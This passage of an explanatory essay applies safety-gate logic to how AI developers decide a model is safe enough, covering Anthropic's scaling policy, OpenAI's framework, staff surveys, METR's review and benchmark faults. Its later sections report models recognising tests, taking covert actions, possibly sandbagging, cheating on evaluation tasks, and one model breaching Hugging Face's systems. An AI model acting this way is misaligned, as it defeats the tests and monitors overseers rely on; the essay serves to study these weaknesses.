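Later checks should also be more exact than earlier ones. A check is more exact if it replaces an assumption with a measurement or a better calculation, as the bacterial test does for drug impurities. Two equations with different approximations, like those for corroded pipe, only give the component a second chance to pass. In 2003, better programs than Crater could analyse larger projectiles, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them because comparing their results with tests would have taken too long. An organisation that expects to need a more exact check has to validate it in advance.

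Some checks should act as vetoes, so that a component that fails one is rejected even if it passes the others. A test for cracks is a good candidate in a chain that otherwise measures thickness. A lax check can also work well as a veto, because it rejects few safe components. In the thousand-component example, adding check 3, which is lax, as the last step of the chain raises the gate's false-pass rate from 3.0 to 12.7 per cent. If components must instead pass check 3 as well as either check 1 or check 2, the false-pass rate falls to 0.3 per cent, while the false-fail rate rises from 6 to 10.7 per cent.

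People who hold a veto need enough authority to use it. In 2002, a task force on the space shuttle proposed that an independent safety group hold one of "three keys" to every launch, with NASA and its main contractor holding the others. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed that an independent group must be able to stop a launch, though it did not think the proposal was a perfect solution.

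The organisation should also add up the risk from all acceptances and keep the total within a set limit, as in NRC guidance on the accident sequences that nuclear analysts leave out. Suppose the owner of the 1,000 components will tolerate an average of one unsafe component in service. Acceptances at check 1 contribute 0.2 expected unsafe components and those at check 2 another 0.4, which leaves 0.4 for check 3. Each acceptance at check 3 carries a 3.4 per cent risk, so the owner can accept about 12 components there. Without the limit, the chain would accept about 58, so the owner would have to repair the other 46 or find better evidence for them. This method requires an estimate of the risk at each check. The estimate may be rough, but an engineer who cannot give even an upper estimate has little basis for accepting a component on that check.

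Finally, an independent reviewer should examine components that passed only one check. Reviewing all of them would be expensive, so the reviewer should start with those that failed every earlier check, which are the most likely to be unsafe. If the reviewer examined only the 58 late acceptances and caught half of the unsafe ones, the number of unsafe components in service would fall from 2.5 to about 1.6.

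The reviewer must also be an expert on the specific question under review. During Columbia's flight, managers relied on an engineer they regarded as an authority on the shuttle's heat protection, who told them the foam strike should not be a problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board points out that he was not an expert on reinforced carbon-carbon, the material of the wing's leading edge. A reviewer's independence also depends on who funds the review. As early as 1990, the US General Accounting Office found that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee.

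## How AI developers decide that a model is safe enough to proceed

Companies that develop advanced AI models write most of their own gates, run most of the checks and judge the results themselves. They must decide whether to continue training a model, whether to let their own staff use it, and whether to release it to the public. At each point, they mainly worry that the model may have a dangerous capability, such as helping people build biological weapons, breaking into well-protected computers, or automating AI research.

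A developer usually sets a threshold for each of these capabilities and plans stricter safeguards for models that cross it. To check whether a model is below the threshold, the developer uses *rule-out evaluations*, which test tasks that any model with the dangerous capability should be able to do. A model passes the safety check if it does badly at these tasks. For example, a model that can't speed up a short program can't replace AI researchers.

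Rule-out evaluations resemble the conservative first level of a vessel assessment. A model that does well on the tasks fails the evaluation, but it may still be below the threshold, because the tasks are only a small part of the dangerous work. Many of these fails are therefore likely to be false fails, so the developer needs further checks, and its gate becomes a fallback chain.

### The best of many attempts

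A single attempt is a poor measure of what a model can do at its best. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5 per cent of attempts, a tester who tries once will usually see it fail, but one who tries 30 times has a 79 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. People who want to misuse the model can also keep trying, and they may need only one success.

Taking the highest of several scores makes a dangerous model less likely to pass, because a high score counts against the model. This is the opposite of the corroded vessel case, where taking the highest estimate made a weak vessel more likely to pass. A developer that requires every attempt to stay below the threshold is using a pass-if-all rule.

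Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports the tests the company ran before releasing this language model in February 2026. Anthropic tested several snapshots, which are copies saved at different points in training, including some without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. For AI research ability, it ran 30 trials of every evaluation and usually reported the highest score. In its record of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its evaluations before October 2024 did not use the best of several attempts.

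Even 30 attempts may be too few. If a model succeeds on 1 per cent of attempts, there is a 74 per cent chance that all 30 will fail, but a determined user who makes 300 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

The result also depends on the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to speed up a kernel, a small program that does the core calculations of an AI system. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 8 hours to make it 200 times faster and 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. The model's best result was a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. If evaluators had only made more attempts with the standard scaffold, they might never have found that the model could do work that takes an expert 40 hours.

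The highest score can exaggerate the danger too. Many attempts help a user only if she can recognise the successful one, which is easy with a program that either runs or crashes but hard with a laboratory procedure she can't test. The best score may also come from cheating. For example, Opus 4.6 consistently used forbidden methods in two parts of a kernel test. A model that does a researcher's job once in 30 attempts can't replace a researcher, so for some tasks Anthropic compares the average score with the threshold.

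### Anthropic's policy as a decision rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Its threshold for automated AI research has two parts, and Anthropic considers it crossed if either is true:

- *Replacement*: its models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost.
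- *Acceleration*: AI progress has dramatically accelerated, probably because of automated AI research.

Acceleration in turn requires two findings. Progress must be at least twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI, and it must be plausible that automation is a substantial cause. If models normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, doubling the rate means an 81-fold improvement, or two years' progress in one. The rule can be written in two ways:

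crossed = replacement or (doubling and automation)

not crossed = no replacement and (no doubling or no automation)

As with the gas detectors, "or" becomes "and" when the rule describes acceptance instead of alarm. Anthropic has to rule out both replacement and acceleration to clear a model, which is a pass-if-all rule. But it can rule out acceleration on either of two grounds, so the pass-if-all rule contains a pass-if-any rule.

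The July revision settled a difficult case for that inner rule. In this case, progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, but the tools double it, so the rate stays the same. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold is not crossed, because the trend may well continue rather than accelerate. That decision is reasonable as long as the slowdown lasts. If the slowdown ended, the rate of progress would double and the threshold would be crossed, even though the models had not changed.

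A model that crosses the threshold is "highly capable" in the policy's terms. This does not by itself stop development, and Anthropic's commitments then depend on its competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
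| All competitors that have or will soon have such models can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first two rows do not cover the case where at least one competitor has a highly capable model and weak safeguards. Anthropic has no commitment to delay in that case, though the policy says the company would still strongly consider pausing. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the first version of the policy was stricter. It committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

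Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a developer that pauses alone may leave the lead to companies with weaker protections. This argument is about whether pausing would help, not whether the model is safe. The policy's approval rules reflect this difference. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve the company's risk assessment. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors create anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve it.

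### Release with safeguards at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks dangerous capabilities in three areas, including biology and chemistry, and distinguishes "High" from "Critical" capability. Until April 2025, OpenAI said it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the revised framework, OpenAI would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had appropriate safeguards, and a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

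A model can therefore qualify because it lacks the capability, or because it has the capability but also has sufficient safeguards. Relying on safeguards differs from using a more lenient calculation, because safeguards such as filters and access limits change what people can do with the model, much as new metal changes a corroded vessel. If the repair is sound, someone who accepts the vessel is not ignoring the check it failed.

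The weak point is the standard for deciding whether safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, says it is very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need that its safeguards against misuse work. Without a clear standard, a company can make this second ground for proceeding easier to meet as pressure to release grows.

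A rival's release is a much weaker reason to proceed than either of these. A second model may add less harm because attackers already have an alternative. But if OpenAI and a competitor each accept a dangerous model because the other has one, neither needs evidence that its own model is safe.

### How Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 under an earlier version of its policy, which set the threshold for AI research at the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher. A model that crossed this threshold would need strong security against theft. Anthropic would also have to write a case that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level.

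The first step in the chain was a set of automated tests. This table gives results from Anthropic's system card.

| Task | Threshold | Result for Opus 4.6 | Threshold reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel | 100 times faster | Above 100 times on average | yes |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times | yes |
| Improve a weaker model's score on a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 | yes |
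| Train a four-legged robot to move | 12 | 20.96 and 21.99 in two versions | yes |
| Forecast a time series, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 | no |
| Write a compiler for a new programming language | 90% of tests | 98% of basic tests, 66% of complex ones | only on basic tests |
| Fix 45 difficult software problems | More than 22.5 on average | 21.24 | no |

A model can exceed limits set for a higher threshold without exceeding those set for a lower one. This model stayed just below the limit on the software problems, which belong to the lower threshold, but exceeded several limits meant for the higher threshold. Under a pass-if-any rule, Anthropic could have cleared the model on any one of the last three rows. Instead, it concluded that the model had saturated most of the automated tests, meaning that it scored too high for them to help rule out the capability.

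The decision then relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of Anthropic's technical staff. They judged whether better scaffolding and tools were more than 50 per cent likely to make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, 11 said this was unlikely, 3 said it was likely, and 2 said the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the other five. It reported that each had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as 0 of 16.

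Anthropic had some reason to question the five answers, since several of these people had also given answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. But it followed up only with those who thought the model was capable, which could lower their number but not raise it. A drug manufacturer that retested only its failed samples would introduce the same bias. If 1 in 10 respondents had misunderstood the question, about one of the 11 who answered "unlikely" would have too, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold.

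METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined the survey in detail in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It found that one of the five had never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it. The accurate result was therefore that 15 respondents put the chance below 50 per cent and one gave no clear answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in its risk report.

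The answer options were a bigger problem, because the lowest one was a chance of less than 50 per cent. A person who thought the chance was 45 per cent gave the same answer as one who thought it was close to zero, so even a unanimous result would not show that the risk was very low. METR also thought the wording might have influenced the answers, because a label above the main question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

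The sample was also small. If 16 randomly chosen people all say no, up to 17 per cent of the staff might still say yes, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The survey also measured only opinion, and METR's earlier experiments on software developers had made it sceptical that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

A more basic objection is that the survey covered only full replacement of researchers, so a correct "no" would not rule out dangerous acceleration that falls short of this. Progress could accelerate enormously if AI systems ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the research direction. The policy's current threshold partly addresses this by also counting acceleration without full replacement if the overall rate of progress doubles.

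METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. It based this on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original risk report. The decision in February could not have relied on public use, which began only with the release.

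Anthropic called its case for ruling out the capability "more tenuous than for any previous model" and, in addition to the survey, prepared a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. The policy required this kind of written case for models above the threshold, and Opus 4.6 already had the required level of security. So if the staff were wrong about the model, Anthropic would already have met the main requirements, at least in form. This is better than an ordinary fallback chain, in which nothing protects the public if the last check is wrong. Anthropic published the report on 10 February, after the launch.

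### The same pattern in biology

Anthropic had a similar problem with its higher threshold for biological weapons, which was about whether a model could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. Its automated tests no longer ruled out this capability, so Anthropic relied mainly on trials with people and on experts who probed the model for dangerous abilities.

In one trial, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology wrote plans for new biological procedures, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. Anthropic had decided beforehand that the result would count as a warning only if the group with the model did significantly better and at least some participants succeeded fully. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the experts did not broadly judge any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. The model had clearly helped, but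 it passed because the second condition was not met.

In another trial, experts planned how to reconstruct a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical failures in each plan, up to a maximum of 18. Anthropic had said in earlier rounds that an average below 4.5 would be an important warning, but after consulting experts it lowered this limit to 1.8 because it thought the lower figure better reflected the obstacles in a real laboratory. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so the change did not affect this decision. But a later model whose users averaged 3 failures would trigger the warning only under the old limit.

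### Clearing a model by comparison

Human trials are slow, so developers often compare a new model with one they have already assessed. If the older model was safe enough and the new one is no more dangerous, the new one is safe enough too. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, makes the same kind of comparison.

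Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a separate risk analysis only when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. The company can cover other models in its next Risk Report, which comes out every three to six months and may treat similar models together. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework explaining how its practices align with the code.

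A comparison of this kind is sound only if three things are true:

- The assessment of the older model was right.
- The new model is no more dangerous in any relevant area, and not just on average.
- People will use the new model with similar tools, access and safeguards.

An overall ranking is not enough for the second condition. Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower than Opus 4.5 on one set of virology tasks (0.79 against 0.845), but higher on questions about creative biology (0.603 against 0.524). The third condition matters if the older model was available only to a small group of trusted customers, because releasing an equally capable model to everyone could create a much larger risk.

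Small differences can also add up over a series of comparisons. Suppose a developer treats any increase in capability below 10 per cent as insignificant, and each new model is 8 per cent more capable than the one before. If the developer compares each model only with its predecessor, it could release ten in a row without a full assessment. The tenth would be about 2.16 times as capable as the last fully assessed model (1.08¹⁰ ≈ 2.16). If the developer instead compared each model with the last fully assessed one, the second release would trigger a new assessment, because it would be about 17 per cent more capable (1.08² ≈ 1.17).

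In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic warns of a "frog-boiling effect" in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold. For this reason, it did not treat the creative biology scores, which rose from 0.488 to 0.524 and then 0.603 over three models, as strong evidence that the capability was absent. Anthropic also rates Sonnet 5's alignment risk, the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, as "very low", the same label it gave earlier Sonnet models, although it considers the risk higher than it was for them.

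The current policy doesn't define "significantly more capable" in numbers. An older version required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements, so a series of small improvements could lead to an assessment. The regular Risk Reports can now account for such improvements because they must analyse the absolute risk that remains, provided that Anthropic does not base that analysis on another comparison.

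Developers can also change the thresholds. In February, the threshold was whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, but by July it was whether models could replace the whole research staff. Anthropic later concluded that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the newer threshold. Its research abilities were comparable to those of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, and it was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. A model that fits this description could still be able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher.

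Anthropic also revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, known as CB-2, in May. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in company documents, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the earlier definition focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new one requires a model to substitute for scarce, world-leading expertise throughout a weapon's development. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic considers this a clarification. But helping a team is easier than replacing its leading specialist, so a model might have met the old definition without meeting the new one. Saying that two successive models are both "below CB-2" is therefore informative only if both assessments used the same definition.

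When a developer clears a model by comparing it with an older one, any error in the older model's assessment carries over. Anthropic cleared Opus 5 on alignment risk partly because it was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low risk. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports "increased uncertainty" after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. If such incidents show that Anthropic misjudged an older model, it would also have to reconsider every model it cleared by comparison with that one. The makers of the Grenfell panels similarly relied on a fire test of an earlier product.

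### Acting before the evidence is clear

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model still in development, has Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI acted without waiting for proof. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

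On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that further tests had established that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model that OpenAI had designated Critical. If the company had waited for this result before applying the stricter controls, people could have worked on the model without them for another 25 days.

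OpenAI and Anthropic handled uncertainty differently. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged a "gray zone" but still judged the model to be below the threshold, and it prepared the sabotage report as an extra precaution. OpenAI treated a model that might be above the threshold as if it were, so an inconclusive test counts as a fail in its gate until there is better evidence or the safeguards are ready.

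How much doubt should be enough depends on the cost of each error. Suppose that going ahead with a dangerous model without strict safeguards does *R* times as much harm as imposing them on a model that doesn't need them. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, strict safeguards are worthwhile when:

*pR* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/(1 + *R*)

If the two errors are equally bad, the limit is 50 per cent, which was the cutoff in Anthropic's survey. If a false pass is nine times as bad as the other error, the limit falls to 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the limit falls to 1 per cent. METR recommended adding a survey option for a chance below 1 per cent or letting people give any percentage. Either change would let Anthropic choose a cutoff that reflects how harmful a false pass would be.

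Acting on doubt can interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse, which could slow or stop long tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, users may have to review a flagged action, while a task that a company runs through OpenAI's programming interface will stop.

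The Critical designation did not rule out a release. OpenAI planned to make a version of Astra broadly available while limiting access to its most powerful cyber tools, so the safety of the release depended on whether the safeguards worked. Another of OpenAI's unreleased models had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which gave the company reason to examine the safeguards closely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

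### Speed, cost and outside review

Developers have good reason to start with quick checks. The creative biology trial could take up to 400 hours of specialists' time, not counting graders' time, and it informed only one threshold for one model. Anthropic published the cards for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 only 33 days apart. If each model had needed a full set of human trials, the company would have had to delay releases or run smaller, less reliable trials. Even for Opus 4.6, it ran the longer trials on an earlier snapshot and used automated tests to check that the final model had comparable abilities.

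Frequent testing can also make the tests less thorough. Anthropic once required a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements, but found that this led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. In October 2024, it extended the interval to six months. It also stopped specifying the tests in advance, because a fixed list might miss new dangers or be too conservative.

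Flexibility in testing is useful when models' abilities change faster than the tests. But if a company can choose a new check after a model has failed the old ones, it can keep looking until it finds one that the model passes. Anthropic had no preset limit for the staff survey, though it expected a model above the threshold to get many positive answers. It could set a limit for each test before seeing the results and still be free to improve its tests.

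In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi thinks that Anthropic was right to release the model with the existing safeguards, but that its decision process is breaking down and may not give the right answer for more capable models. In an earlier post on the model's system card, thezvi objects that Anthropic relied on a staff survey to go ahead when its usual methods no longer worked, but considers every other developer's system worse.

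Outside reviewers could reduce developers' control over their own gates, but so far they have had little power to stop a release. METR began its official review of Anthropic's risk report on 6 March and shared its final versions on 27 April, months after Opus 4.6 went on sale. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it made no redactions. METR wants to limit this right in future to removing sensitive information.

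Anthropic's current policy requires an outside review only if a risk report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report, but it does not have to wait for those comments before releasing a model.

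## Errors that several AI evaluations share

When one evaluation leaves doubt about a model, its developer can add others, as Anthropic did with the staff survey and the sabotage report for Opus 4.6. The extra checks help only if they can fail for different reasons. AI evaluations can fail together from a common cause, as can the shutdown channels to which engineers apply the beta factor. Researchers have measured several such causes in AI evaluations.

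### Models that recognise a test

A behavioural test puts a model in an invented situation and records what it does. The result is useful only if the model would act the same way in ordinary use, and it may not if it can detect that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, described an experimental training run. The share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned a test, a measure of evaluation awareness, rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during the run.

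OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) mainly examines covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts task-relevant information. It reports that special training cut the rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. OpenAI cautions that evaluation awareness may have distorted these results. Part of the drop may have occurred because the models recognised more tests rather than because they had become more honest.

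Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks but never in a test that it recognises. If it recognises 2 per cent of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 9.8 per cent. The measured rate falls to 7.9 per cent if it recognises 20.6 per cent of tests, and to 2 per cent if it recognises 80 per cent. A developer with a limit of 5 per cent would accept the model on that last result. More runs of the same test would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error. Requiring the model to pass five tests of different behaviours would add little protection, because recognition lowers all five results together.

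Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six OpenAI models respect warnings. They compared a safety test with similar real tasks from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones. Yet all six respected warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test.

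The models often misjudged what the test was for. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, they succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time, perhaps because they mistook the warning for one. The study covers only six models, and its real tasks only approximately match the test cases, but it shows that a developer cannot correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that models behave better in tests.

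OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that the models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. The test can therefore help a developer compare two models even if both scores are wrong. It is much less useful for a gate with a fixed limit, which depends on accurate scores. OpenAI also expects more capable models to recognise tests that seemed realistic to earlier ones, so a developer can't assume that a test validated on one generation will work on the next.

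For tests of dangerous capabilities, the greater worry is a false pass. A model might *sandbag*, or deliberately do worse than it could. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic considers this possible, whether people instruct the model to do it or the model chooses to. Anthropic also thinks models may understand its monitoring better than its researchers believe. If so, the same ability could weaken both pre-release tests and the monitoring meant to catch what they miss.

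Researchers try to detect evaluation awareness and covert actions partly by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The percentages for evaluation awareness count only what the models wrote down, so they may be too low. OpenAI's results on covert actions also depend on whether researchers can read and trust this reasoning. If it became unreliable, researchers would lose a way to find covert actions and to check whether the tests for them work. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that three former OpenAI safety researchers had raised concerns about new model designs that could be harder to understand or control.

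### How to count cheating

Whether a model passes can depend on the scoring rule, even when everyone agrees on what the model did. METR (2026) had this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids.

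| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a developer had to add safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, one working week. Based on the same actions, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass this gate if cheating counted as failure and fail it under either of the other scoring rules. If the limit were 100 hours, it would fail only if cheating counted as success.

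The reason is easy to see with a plain success rate. In *n* attempts, let *h* be the number of honest successes and *c* the number of attempts with cheating. The three rules give:

*h*/*n* ≤ *h*/(*n* − *c*) ≤ (*h* + *c*)/*n*

If a model makes 100 attempts at a task, with 40 honest successes, 20 cases of cheating and 40 ordinary failures, it scores 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if those attempts are excluded and 60 per cent if cheating counts as success. In a test for a dangerous capability with a maximum passing score of 45 per cent, the model passes only if cheating counts as failure. A developer that chose how to count cheating after seeing the results would give the model three chances to pass.

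METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives the lowest score. This makes sense if the aim is to credit a model only for work done properly. In a danger test, however, a model that cheated might still have been able to do the task honestly. If the danger is computer hacking, exploiting a bug in the test environment may even be evidence of the dangerous skill. When METR discarded the attempts instead, it had no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model.

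METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Those scores are useful additional evidence, but a model that cheats on METR's tasks may also cheat on other benchmarks, so the scores may be unreliable for the same reason as METR's figures.

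METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to hide it. A better test result is therefore reassuring only if the developer has other reasons to believe that the test still detects misbehaviour.

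### Faulty test questions

Benchmark scores can also be wrong because the questions themselves are flawed. SWE-bench is a set of programming problems from public software projects, in which a model must change a program so that it passes hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which many developers then used to measure progress.

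OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the solution that the problem description did not specify, and in 26 they checked for functions it did not mention.

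The sample consisted of problems that were difficult for a model, so 59.4 per cent is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems had no faults, 16.4 per cent of the benchmark would be faulty. OpenAI also found that, for some tasks, the leading models it checked could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem, which had evidently been in their training data.

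OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark, while a panel of five engineers per task found 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent.

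Models' best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If the engineers were right about the 249 broken tasks, only 482 tasks were sound. A score of 80.3 per cent means about 587 successes, so at least 105 of them must have been on broken tasks. A broken task does not always make a model fail, and its effect on a danger test depends on the fault:

| Fault | Effect on the score | Likely error in a danger test |
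|---|---|---|
| Tests reject correct solutions | Too low | False pass |
| The description omits a necessary requirement | Too low | False pass |
| Tests accept incomplete solutions | Too high | False alarm |
| The model saw the solution in training | Too high | False alarm |

These errors are reversed in a test where a high score counts in the model's favour, such as one on respecting warnings. Faults of both kinds in one benchmark may partly cancel out, but a developer cannot rely on this because the balance between them varies by model.

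Small faults matter most when a model is close to the limit, as Opus 4.6 was on Anthropic's 45 software problems. Its average was 21.24, and the limit was 22.5. If faulty tests had rejected correct solutions to two problems in every run, its corrected average would have been 23.24, which is above the limit.

Both benchmarks take their tasks from the histories of software projects, where programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change, not to judge every correct solution. Replacing one benchmark with the other therefore did not remove the common cause of errors. Several companies can also use the same benchmark, so its errors can affect their gates at the same time.

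### Different arguments for the same model

A developer can try to avoid relying on a single kind of test by writing a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing a model as well as deploying it. In a safety case, the developer has to explain why the evidence supports the claim and which assumptions it needs, which a list of scores doesn't require.

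*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that can support a claim that an AI system is safe. Evaluation awareness could undermine all four if the evidence comes mainly from behavioural tests.

| Argument | Reason that the model is safe | What the tests must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It cannot cause a catastrophe | They bring out its full abilities |
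| Control | Safeguards would stop it even if it tried | They challenge the safeguards as hard as a real attempt would |
| Trustworthiness | It would not cause a catastrophe although it could | It behaves in real use as it does in tests |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe | The advisers are themselves trustworthy |

Inability and control can be true alternatives, as in OpenAI's framework, because a model that is clearly dangerous can still have sound safeguards. But if the inability argument fails because the model may have sandbagged the tests, the developer has to ask whether it also held back when testers used it to attack the safeguards.

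Evaluators can suppose that one assumption is false and check which arguments still hold. If a model recognises every test, a low score is no longer evidence of inability, and good behaviour is no longer evidence of trustworthiness. An argument that the model runs on computers with no outside connection may still hold because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves, but the isolation needs its own evidence.

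Anthropic has sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers cannot rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, sandbag tests or undermine monitoring. The sketches therefore draw on other evidence, about the model's internal workings, the controls on its actions and what its training rewarded. This evidence is more varied than three behavioural tests, but each kind still depends on its own assumptions, such as that researchers have correctly interpreted the model's internal workings.

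### What engineers of critical systems expect

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby compare AI safety frameworks with the engineering of critical systems such as aircraft flight controls. They ask what the system is, how good it has to be, how its criticality should affect its development, and how much people should trust it. Bloomfield also co-wrote the analysis of two-line safety arguments.

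They worry that AI developers draw the system's boundary too narrowly. A model's tools, users and surroundings can all affect the risk, so testing the model alone may miss it. Developers also say too little about which risks are tolerable, and their methods lack a theory that would justify high confidence in how a model will behave outside the tests.

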